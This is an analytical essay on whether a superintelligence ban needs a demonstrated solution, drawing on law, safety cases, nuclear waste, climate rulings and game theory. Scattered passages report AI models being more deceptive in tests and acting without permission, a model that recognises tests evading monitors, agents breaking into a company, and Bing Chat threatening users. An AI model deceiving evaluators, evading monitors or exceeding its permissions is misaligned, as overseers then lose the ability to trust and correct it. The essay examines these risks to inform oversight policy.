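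Massachusetts limited children under 12 to ten hours of factory work a day in 1842. By the time reformers founded the National Child Labor Committee in 1904, they had six decades of state laws to copy from. Congress passed a precise federal law in 1916. It kept goods out of interstate commerce if they came from factories that employed children under 14 or mines that employed children under 16, and it limited 14- and 15-year-olds in factories to eight hours a day. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1918 because it held that Congress had exceeded its power over commerce, not because the law was vague.

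The reformers then tried broader language. In 1924 Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment that would have let it "limit, regulate, and prohibit the labor of persons under 18 years of age", leaving the details to ordinary laws passed later. Opponents said that Washington would be able to stop a 17-year-old from doing chores on the family farm, and too few states ratified the amendment. It also failed because some employers wanted cheap workers and many people distrusted federal power in general. But opponents could not have made the argument about farm chores if the amendment had used a narrower term than "labor".

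The law that lasted, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, set a general minimum working age of 16, raised it to 18 for hazardous jobs, and exempted much farm work. Tegmark is right that nobody needed these distinctions to see that a seven-year-old should not work in a mill. People could agree on the clear cases while arguing about the others for a century. Ball can reply that an inspector can find a seven-year-old in a mill, but a law against superintelligence has to work before a clear case exists.

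### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a more theoretical defence of agreement among people who disagree about fundamentals. Suppose three councillors vote for the same speed hump. One wants to protect children, another wants less noise, and the third hopes drivers will switch to the bypass. They can build the hump without settling which reason is best. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein argues that courts often work like this. Participants agree on the result of a case and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without offering a larger theory than the case requires. He thinks this promotes social stability and lets people with different values show each other respect.

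The Statement's signatories look like these councillors, since people with quite different worries signed the same text. But when Sunstein's participants can't agree on an abstraction, they look for something more specific that they can agree on. When a court decides a case, it also tells somebody to pay or to stop. The signatories, by contrast, agreed on the word "prohibition", which they interpret in different ways.

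The Statement better fits a second kind of agreement, which is on an abstract formulation such as freedom of speech or equality under the law. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes this kind from agreement on particular practices, and he argues that it is crucial to making a constitution. People who would never agree on which speech to protect can still agree to protect speech. This supports the view that a general aim can come first. But the United States also has courts that decide, case by case, what freedom of speech covers, and people mostly obey them, while nobody does that job for the Statement.

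Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They addressed the split between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more powerful future systems. They proposed that the two groups cooperate on policies both want and set aside their disagreement about why. For example, both could support rules against AI-generated disinformation, one group to protect current elections and the other to help society think clearly when more dangerous systems arrive.

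They argue that such an agreement makes sense when the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and the practical problem is urgent. They admit that both conditions are judgments others may contest. Their best historical example is the group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them. Those scientists stayed in close agreement on concrete policy goals and had links to policymakers and to Soviet scientists.

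Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement can be brittle if it skips the reasons, because nobody knows in advance which new question will break it. For the Statement, that question is likely to be when to lift the prohibition. They also call such agreements a stopgap. A community that settles too quickly on one policy may cut short the discussion that would have led it to a better one.

Their most serious warning is about agreements that never get beyond broad principles, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds" scenario because people who appear to agree stop arguing openly about their differences but still have no policy. They recommend tying the agreement to concrete goals that somebody can act on. The Statement is more specific than their example, since it names something to prohibit, but by their standard it should lead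 to a draft law fairly soon.

### Discussing the problem before the solution

A different argument for waiting comes from psychology. Norman Maier, who studied group decisions at the University of Michigan, advised groups not to propose solutions until they had discussed the problem as thoroughly as possible. The psychologist Robyn Dawes repeated the advice in his 1988 textbook *Rational Choice in an Uncertain World*, and Yudkowsky quoted Dawes in an October 2007 essay, "Hold Off on Proposing Solutions". The reasoning is that once people propose solutions, the group discusses the merits of those solutions, the proposers become attached to them, and better ideas never come up.

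Maier had experimental evidence from an exercise that Dawes describes. Three people played workers on an assembly line who rotated among three jobs of different difficulty, and a fourth played their foreman. The most able worker insisted on rotating to avoid boredom. The least able worker struggled with the harder jobs but had gone along with rotating. An efficiency expert had recommended that they stop rotating and each take the job that matched their ability, which would raise output by 20%. Groups without Maier's instruction to discuss the problem first immediately began to argue about productivity and boredom. Groups with the instruction were much more likely to find a compromise, in which the two more able workers swapped jobs and the third kept the easiest one. This raised output by 19% and relieved most of the boredom.

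This is good evidence about one kind of problem. The exercise had an answer that was nearly best for everyone, and the people who had to carry it out were all in the room. Dawes used the rule with groups he led and thought their solutions improved, but he said he had no objective way to measure this. Neither he nor Maier tested it on rivals who might cheat on the solution once they found it.

The Statement also fits Maier's advice poorly, because he told people to begin with the problem, and a prohibition is already a kind of solution. A group that followed him strictly would first ask why companies race and what each government fears, rather than call for a ban. The 2023 sentence about extinction risk fits his advice better because it states a problem and its importance but leaves the remedy open.

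Still, Maier's rule explains how Yudkowsky could publish "Applause Lights" and "Hold Off on Proposing Solutions" within weeks of each other. In the first he criticized a speaker for calling for democratic AI without saying how it would work, and in the second he warned against proposing solutions too soon. A person can follow both pieces of advice by saying "this is a serious problem and I don't know how to solve it." By his own account, the speaker, Jamais Cascio, had said something close to this.

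### People who did both

Several people who defended the Statement without a plan later promoted a detailed one. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, and Lawfare introduced it as Kokotajlo's policy recommendation. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing his interview with 80,000 Hours, stress that the plan is not a prediction. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi, 2026) presented it favourably. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but is not listed as a co-author, promoted it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

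Alexander's post also gives some support to the other side of the argument. He complained that "nobody has a plan" for what to do if AI turns out to be as powerful as he expects. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, he wants readers to ask whether that person has any vision of the eventual outcome. He also cited the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape what follows. On that view, people need to draft plans before everyone agrees, because agreement may come suddenly and not last.

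None of this contradicts what he and Kokotajlo said in October 2025, because they were defending only an aim. Plan A makes a larger claim, that the United States and China could jointly hold back superintelligence until 2040, so its supporters have to explain why neither country would cheat. A signatory of the Statement who also says the problem is solved, because everyone could agree not to build superintelligence, must likewise explain why no one would cheat.

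## The case that whoever claims a solution must demonstrate it

An explanation of why nobody would cheat can be detailed and plausible but still wrong. Some people therefore think that whoever claims to have a solution should supply evidence that it works before anyone relies on it.

This is a view about the *burden of proof*, the rule that determines which side must produce evidence and which side wins if neither does. Suppose someone in the village worries that speed humps will delay ambulances, and nobody has measured the delay. With the same evidence, the council must wait if it has to show that the humps are harmless, but construction can go ahead if the objector has to show that they are harmful.

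### Assuming that control is possible

Research on keeping advanced AI under control assumes that the problem has a solution. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) says that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they spend resources on it. The best-known unsolvable problem is writing a program that can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. Yampolskiy found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that people could control a superintelligence in principle.

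He sets a demanding standard for control. He considers the hardest case, an AI that keeps improving itself until it is superintelligent, and thinks partial safety is worth nothing if the AI could cause extinction.

Yampolskiy's comparison with computer science supports his case less than he suggests. Engineers can prove that particular programs will stop, even though no program can determine this for every program. Yampolskiy himself says that people can fully verify a simple tic-tac-toe program. Likewise, a developer needs one superintelligence that people can control, not a method that works on every possible AI. But Yampolskiy is right that nobody had shown that even one such design exists.

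Yampolskiy goes further and claims to show that the problem is unsolvable. Part of his argument is about a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. If the AI obeys literally, it may stop in the middle of a motorway, but if it decides for itself what would be good for the passenger, the passenger is no longer in control. He also points to a paradox: an AI that is ordered to disobey can obey only by disobeying. This shows that no machine can carry out every possible order, but people can't either, and a car that ignored this one order would be no more dangerous.

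Claims of impossibility need evidence too. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that it is "an enormously strong statement" to say something cannot be done, since that covers every approach anyone will ever think of. Someone who says a solution exists has an easier task, because one working design would prove it and refute the claim of impossibility. An example isn't always necessary, since mathematicians can sometimes prove that something exists without a method for finding it.

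Neither side has proved its case about superintelligence, so the default matters. If Yampolskiy is right, scientists can never honestly agree that superintelligence is safe, and a prohibition that lasts until they do is permanent.

### OpenAI's claim in 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Aligning an AI means making it act as its developers intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. When OpenAI offered grants to outside researchers that December, it said of alignment, "we think it is a solvable problem".

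The team claimed that a solution existed and also outlined a method for reaching it. It would build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, check that AI thoroughly, and then use many copies of it to work on aligning more capable systems. OpenAI also accepted the burden of proof, saying in its announcement that solving the problem included giving evidence and arguments that would convince other researchers.

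The team's best-known experiment used a weak AI to stand in for human supervisors. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labeled examples, often wrongly, and the researchers trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor and reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5. This was encouraging, but the method worked poorly on the kind of data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and nobody knew whether it would work for humans supervising a superintelligence.

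Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20%. This doesn't show that alignment is unsolvable, because the plan broke down over resources rather than machine learning. It required a company in a commercial race to keep giving a fifth of its computing power to a team with no product to sell.

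Alignment was still unsolved in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

### Tegmark's limits and Ball's reply

Max Tegmark wants the law to require AI companies to demonstrate that their products are safe before selling them. In the debate with Dean Ball that Shapira published, he proposed that regulators state how much risk society will accept and let companies decide how to meet that limit. For example, a regulator doesn't need a rule against lead in antibiotics, because a company whose antibiotic contains lead will find that it can't show the drug is safe and will try it without lead. Tegmark guessed that leading AI companies spend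 about 1% of their budgets on safety and that drug companies spend far more, and he expects the requirement to close that gap.

His main example was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness. Tegmark said it had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs, which is wrong. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, where it never went on general sale. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept telling the manufacturer that its evidence of safety was inadequate. The true story supports Tegmark's argument better than his version does, because Kelsey first held the drug back on the grounds that the company had not shown it was safe, before she knew that it damaged fetuses.

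Ball replied that most regulators don't ask anyone to prove a negative. Nobody can prove that a plane won't crash, so the Federal Aviation Administration asks for positive statements about its parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard. The agency may also regulate the blade manufacturer, including how information moves through the business and who is responsible for risk. Tegmark agreed with all of this but said the government ultimately wants a number, such as how many hours a plane flies on average before something fails. Ball thought this was true in principle but "considerably more complicated" in practice.

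The example of nuclear reactors, which Tegmark offered as a model, gives Ball's argument some support. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one severe accident in 10,000 years of operation as a guideline. But it also requires companies to include an emergency cooling system, backup power and a containment structure, so they cannot meet the guideline however they like.

To be 95% confident from operating records alone that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year, a regulator would need about 30,000 years of reactor operation without an accident. The world's power reactors together have run for roughly 20,000 years, with several meltdowns, so engineers instead calculate the risk from the parts. Suppose the main power supply for the cooling pumps fails once in ten years, and each of two backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the probability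 of all three happening together is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years.

But suppose one in a hundred main power failures comes with a flood that disables both generators. Such floods alone have a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, so the reactor now loses all power about once in 1,000 years. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply and the tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators.

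Unlike a turbine, an AI model has no parts with known failure rates. Ball asked what the positive statements about safety would be for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark didn't give a list, and left the question to the companies and the independent experts they would have to persuade.

They also disagreed about when regulators should write standards. Ball said good standards come from experience. People use a technology, some of them get hurt, courts assign liability, and eventually governments write down what everyone has learned. Officials who set standards without this experience tend to make them unrealistic and burdensome. Tegmark agreed that this process had worked for cars and fire, but said it doesn't work for technologies so powerful that one mistake is too many, such as hydrogen bombs, which nobody is allowed to buy and experiment with.

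Ball also put a burden of proof on Tegmark's side, saying he had not seen persuasive evidence of how, mechanically, AI would cause extinction. He opposed creating a broad new regulator until somebody had shown it was necessary, whereas Tegmark wanted dangerous systems kept off the market until their developers had shown them to be safe.

### Safety cases

Other industries use a *safety case* for this purpose, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the idea to safety-critical industries and want developers of advanced AI to learn from them. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case from every offshore operator.

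A safety case can be worthless. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who wrote the safety case missed the fire hazard because they already assumed the plane was safe after more than 30 years of flying.

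*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why an AI system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose unacceptable risk. Clymer and colleagues, in another 2024 paper, give four arguments a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do great harm, or, if AI has become much more capable than people, that credible AI advisers vouch for the system.

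The argument from inability is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds as AI improves. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The month before, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold while it collected "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run ten days after announcing the hold, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had to produce evidence before continuing, but it also decided when the evidence was good enough.

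On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more formal version of this rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI calls these "an aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

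卜's Chinese-language news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review is meant to work. After the training team writes its safety case, another team member writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a priority alert goes off during training and nobody responds in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and if someone finds a new problem that undermines it, all the affected runs stop.

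OpenAI's guidelines look much more like an implementation plan than most promises about AI safety. They specify who acts, how others check their work and what happens if a step fails. The dissent sensibly guards against what went wrong with the Nimrod, where nobody had the job of arguing that the plane was dangerous. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

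thezvi welcomed the guidelines and doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently intelligent system. He worried about an approach that lists risks and deals with each in turn. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

The reactor calculation explains why several safeguards together may give less protection than their individual failure rates suggest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection and says that if one fails, others can help. If three layers each miss one dangerous act in a hundred, and they fail independently, only one act in a million gets past all three. But a model that can recognise a test may behave well during the alignment checks and also know how to avoid the monitors. Its intelligence then defeats both safeguards, just as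 the tsunami disabled multiple generators. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment. This is a good way to find such weaknesses, but it can't show what a stronger model would do.

Outsiders have begun to check some of these claims. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that hard tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Three of these are still negatives, but they are narrow enough for Apollo to refute each with a single example, so they partly answer Ball. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential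 information from its reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi thinks the access falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to let evaluators see what employees can see.

Most developers have judged their own evidence. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's own councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

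In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on their plans to prevent catastrophe from very advanced AI, and none got better than a D. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, wanted proof that the yearly risk of losing control was below one in a hundred million. He said the companies admitted the risk could be one in ten or worse and could not justify their numbers. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and chose what to grade, so its index is not neutral, but the companies had not published a demonstration that would prove the panel wrong.

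### When the standard is too high

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding evidence can prevent people from getting any. They are replying to those who want regulators to wait for proof of harm. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

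Regulators may never get the evidence they are waiting for, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on why. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. Researchers can fairly easily find out whether a model makes openly racist statements, but subtle bias in how it describes people is harder to detect. Regulators who consider only the harms researchers have measured will neglect the others.

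New kinds of disaster are an even bigger problem. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues say this record helped engineers disregard warnings. The record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because even if every launch had a 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

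Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation. They also complain that supporters of evidence-based AI policy make vague proposals. One group listed four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks, and Casper and colleagues reply that nobody could tell when these had been reached. An existing database of AI risks might already satisfy the taxonomy milestone.

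Their argument doesn't count against Tegmark, because the effect of a high standard of proof depends on who must meet it. It protects the developer if a regulator must prove harm before acting, but protects the public if the developer must prove safety before selling. A good reason to put the burden on developers is that they have the models, the training records and the staff who understand them.

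But both sides can set a standard of proof that prevents anyone from meeting it. A strict rule for developers could block the research that might let them meet it, which was part of Ball's objection to the Statement's safety condition. Similarly, if supporters of a prohibition had to show, before any government negotiated a treaty, that inspectors could catch a secret training run in China, they would probably fail, because nobody will let them test inspections there without some agreement.

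Casper and colleagues recommend starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for regulators who want to identify and study AI risks. This seems right for the early stages, because a government can require a company to document its tests without first knowing what the tests will find. In 2025, Newsom signed roughly this type of law, requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

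### Promises about nuclear waste

Legislators and judges have dealt with the same question in other fields. The nuclear industry began building power reactors in the 1950s without a permanent place for the waste, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Engineers were confident they could bury it safely, but by the 1970s some governments no longer considered that confidence enough.

California passed a law in 1976 that stopped the state from approving new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a "demonstrated technology or means" for permanent disposal. The law explicitly did not require a working disposal site. In 1978 the commission concluded that it could not make the finding. Two utilities sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*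 (1983). States may not regulate radiation safety, but the court ruled that California had an economic reason for the law, because a plant with nowhere to send its waste could become very expensive. By 2025 the commission had not made the finding, and nobody had built a new nuclear plant in the state.

Sweden's Stipulation Act of 1977 required the owner of a new reactor to show, before loading fuel, how and where it would store the waste with complete safety. An owner who planned to have the fuel reprocessed also needed a reprocessing contract. Several reactors were nearly ready, so the utilities had a strong incentive to produce a plan, and within a year they had detailed how they would bury waste in deep rock. In 1978 the government said that the utilities had not yet found a large enough body of suitable rock. They drilled more holes at Sternö, on the south coast, and in 1979 the nuclear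 inspectorate accepted the evidence, although most of the geologists it had consulted did not. The reactors started after a referendum in 1980.

The Swedish law succeeded in turning a general assurance into a design that engineers could criticise and improve. But in practice, "complete safety" meant a good enough case on paper. The industry later chose to bury the waste at Forsmark instead of Sternö. As late as 2018, a Swedish court advised the government that the evidence about corrosion of the copper canisters was insufficient. The government approved the site in 2022, and construction began in 2025, 48 years after the law was passed.

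In the rest of the United States, the NRC kept licensing reactors. It said in 1977 that it would stop if it did not have reasonable confidence that someone could and would dispose of the waste safely. It then let two plants, in Minnesota and Vermont, store more used fuel on site. The state of Minnesota and an environmental group challenged this. In *Minnesota v. NRC* (1979), a federal appeals court told the NRC to consider whether there was reasonable assurance of a disposal or storage site elsewhere by 2007–09, when the plants' licences would expire, and if not, whether the fuel could safely stay where it was. The court let both plants keep their extra storage in the meantime.

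The NRC's answer became known as its waste confidence decision. In 1984 the NRC was confident that a permanent repository would open by 2007–09, and in 1990 it pushed that date back to 2025. In 2010, as the government tried to abandon the planned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the NRC dropped the date and said that a repository would be available "when necessary", so its finding now claimed only that a repository would eventually exist.

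New York and other states sued, and in *New York v. NRC* (2012) the same appeals court threw out the 2010 decision. The judges wrote that the NRC "apparently has no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository". They held that environmental law required the agency to study what would happen if no repository ever opened, and to look more carefully at leaks and fires in the pools where plants keep used fuel. The NRC stopped issuing final reactor licences for two years while it did this work. Its 2014 study included a case in which the fuel stays above ground forever, and the court upheld the resulting rule in 2016. The United States still had no permanent repository for this fuel, but the NRC could lawfully license reactors because it had described the consequences of not having one.

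### Promises to cut emissions

Climate laws have led to similar disputes, in which a government is the one claiming a solution. Ireland's climate act of 2015 committed the country to a low-carbon economy by 2050 and required a plan that would "specify the manner" of getting there. In *Friends of the Irish Environment v. Ireland* (2020), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the government's 2017 plan. The judges asked whether a reasonable and interested person could tell from the plan how the government intended to reach the 2050 target. They found parts of it "excessively vague or aspirational" and said it had to cover the whole period to 2050, although it could give less detail for the later years.

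The court did not decide whether the plan would have worked. In 2021 Ireland passed a much stronger law, with emissions limits for each five-year period and a target of cutting emissions 51% by 2030. In May 2025 the country's Environmental Protection Agency projected a cut of at most 23%. So the ruling got the public a more specific plan, but the government was not carrying it out.

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 requires ministers to prepare policies that will enable the country to meet its carbon budgets, which are legal limits on emissions over five years, and to report on those policies to Parliament. The projected cuts in the government's 2021 strategy added up to about 95% of what the 2033–37 budget needed. Friends of the Earth and others sued. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the projected cuts did not have to reach 100%, but that the strategy was unlawful because officials had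 not told the minister how much each policy would contribute, so he could not judge how risky it was to depend on them. The government had also left this information out of its report to Parliament.

The court ordered a new report, and in March 2023 the government published one with numbers for about 97% of the cuts. The same campaigners sued and won again in May 2024. The judge found that the minister had assumed every policy would succeed in full, and that officials' papers did not tell him which ones probably wouldn't. The AI Futures Project hopes that writing out a scenario will expose similar unstated optimistic assumptions. The government published its third attempt in October 2025.

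### What the law asked for

The table compares what each side had to show and what happened if it couldn't.

| Law or ruling | Who had to show something | What they had to show | If they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1976 | Federal government | An approved, demonstrated way to dispose of waste permanently | No new plants |
| Sweden, 1977 | Reactor owner | How and where it would store waste with complete safety | No fuel for the new reactor |
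| *Minnesota v. NRC*, 1979 | NRC | Reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007–09, or of safe storage after that | Not settled, and the plants kept their extra storage |
| *New York v. NRC*, 2012 | NRC | What would happen if no repository opened | The 2010 decision fell, and final reactor licences waited two years |
| Ireland, 2020 | Government | Enough detail for a reasonable, interested reader to see how it would reach the target | The plan fell |
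| UK, 2022 | Minister | How much each policy would contribute | A new report |
| UK, 2024 | Minister | How likely the policies were to fall short | A new plan |

Nobody had to produce a finished solution, and even California's law, which came closest to requiring one, did not require a working site. The later rulings required things that someone who says the AI problem can be solved could also provide, such as what each step contributes, which steps might fail and what happens if they do. The laws in California and Sweden held up new reactors until somebody produced the evidence, and the NRC stopped issuing final licences for two years after it lost in court in 2012. Only the Swedish law quickly led to a detailed engineering plan. The Swedish utilities had expensive reactors standing idle. California's utilities also lost money, but the federal government was responsible for finding the solution.

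The comparison with AI is limited. Each of these bodies applied a statute to a named party that had a duty to explain itself. No law requires the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence to explain anything, and someone who tells a conference that the problem is solvable breaks no rule. The climate statutes had also set a goal, with a deadline and usually a numerical target, before any judge saw a plan. And as with abolition, there was time to try again, but a developer that loses control of a superintelligence may not have that time.

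OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before a model could pass each limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The main measure would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calculates its own scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and its chief scientist concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies.

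## Whether a solution can be known to exist before it is found

People can have excellent grounds for saying that something exists before they can identify it, so a person who says that the AI problem has a solution but can't name it isn't necessarily bluffing. In a village of 400 people, for example, at least two must share a birthday, because a year has at most 366 days. Anyone can be sure of this without knowing which villagers share one.

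Mathematicians call a proof non-constructive if it shows that something exists without producing it. Some non-constructive proofs show that a strategy exists, which is closer to what people want to know about AI.

### A winning move that the proof doesn't reveal

The mathematician David Gale introduced the game of Chomp in 1974. Two players share a rectangular chocolate bar whose top left square is poisoned. They take turns picking a remaining square and eating whatever is left of the rectangle from that square to the bottom right corner. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

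Suppose Ann moves first and Ben second. Every turn removes at least one square and the game has no draws, so one of them must be able to force a win. Assume it is Ben, and let Ann begin by eating only the bottom right square. Ben then has a reply that leaves Ann in a losing position. But every possible bite on a full bar includes the bottom right square, so Ann could have made Ben's bite first and left him in the same losing position. This contradicts the assumption, so Ann must be able to force a win.

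*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) explains that this argument is called strategy-stealing because Ann steals Ben's strategy. It works on every bar larger than one square, but it doesn't show what Ann should do.

On a two-by-two bar, Ann can work out that she should eat the bottom right square first. This leaves the poisoned square with one neighbour to its right and one below. Whichever neighbour Ben eats, Ann eats the other, and Ben is left with the poison. If Ann starts with the top right square instead, the bottom right square goes with it, and Ben eats the bottom left, leaving her the poison. Starting with the bottom left square fails in the same way.

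Larger bars quickly become harder to solve. Simple winning strategies exist for bars with one row, two rows or equal sides, but *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (2026) describes even three rows as substantially harder. To win with three rows and four columns, Ann has to start by eating a two-by-two block from the bottom right corner. With five columns, she has to start by eating the last two squares of the bottom row.

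Gale found only one winning first move on every three-row bar with up to 100 columns, and asked whether the winning first move was always unique. Some bars with more rows have more than one, but Sheiner (2026) proved in *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* that every three-row bar has only one. That proof came 52 years after Gale's question, although the proof that Ann can win takes only a paragraph.

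Bodwin and Grossman asked whether the gap between knowing that a winning first move exists and finding it is unavoidable. They proved that finding one is PSPACE-hard for a broader family of games that includes Chomp. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and few computer scientists expect a fast method. They did not prove this for Chomp itself, although *Combinatorial Game Complexity* (2015) notes that nobody has a fast method for Chomp either.

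An existence claim can be certain and still give almost no help to the person who has to act. An extreme example is any difficult two-player game without draws, with an added rule that the first player begins by choosing which side to play. One of the sides must have a winning strategy, so the first player can certainly win. But to choose the right side, they would have to solve the original game.

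It is just as certain that superintelligence can't harm anyone if nobody builds it, but this only shows what the developers could do together, whereas the Chomp proof shows what Ann can do alone, whatever Ben does. People who ask whether the problem has a solution usually want to know whether some government, company or campaign has a series of moves that would lead all the developers not to build it, and nobody has proved that any of them does.

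The Chomp proof also requires rules that specify every possible move and allow both players the same moves. If Ben had a bite that Ann was not allowed to make, she couldn't steal it and the argument would fail. Nobody has a complete list of the moves open to a government or an AI company, and their options differ.

### Equilibria that exist but may not help

John Nash used strategy stealing to prove that the first player can win the board game Hex. In 1950 he proved a better-known existence theorem, that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium if the players may choose at random.

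Suppose a driver wants to speed on either School Lane or the bypass, and a police officer can watch only one of them. If the driver knows where the officer is, he takes the other road, and if the officer knows which road he will take, she waits there, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. But if each chooses a road by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing, so this is an equilibrium.

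Nash's proof relied on a theorem that guarantees a certain kind of point exists but gives no quick way to find it. In 2006 the computer scientists Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding an equilibrium is, in general, as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Every problem in the class has a solution, but nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, though nobody has proved that none does.

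This result is about games in general, and small ones like the two-developer tables are easy to solve. But if a powerful computer couldn't find the equilibrium of a complicated game in a reasonable time, we shouldn't assume that governments and companies will reach it.

Nash's theorem also does not guarantee a good equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race, but the only equilibrium is for both to race.

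Repetition can change this. Suppose A and B play the same game repeatedly and can see what the other did in each round. Each pauses until the other races, then races forever. Let *d* be the probability that another round follows each round. If both always pause, each gets an average total payoff of 4/(1 − *d*). A developer who races gets 5 once and then 2 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Pausing is at least as good if *d* is one third or more, so a joint pause can be self-enforcing even in a prisoner's dilemma.

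But racing in every round is still an equilibrium, because neither developer gains by pausing alone. There are also unfair equilibria, such as one where A races in every third round and B always pauses, which gives A an average of 4⅓ and B 2⅔. If the game is likely to last long enough, B has reason to accept this, because if B ever races, both will race forever after and B will get only 2 per round.

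The *folk theorem* generalizes this example. For any combination of average payoffs that the players could produce, some equilibrium has roughly those payoffs, as long as the players are patient enough and each gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

Someone could correctly cite the folk theorem to show that either a stable pause or a stable race is possible. Because the theorem allows almost any outcome, it is little help in predicting which one will occur.

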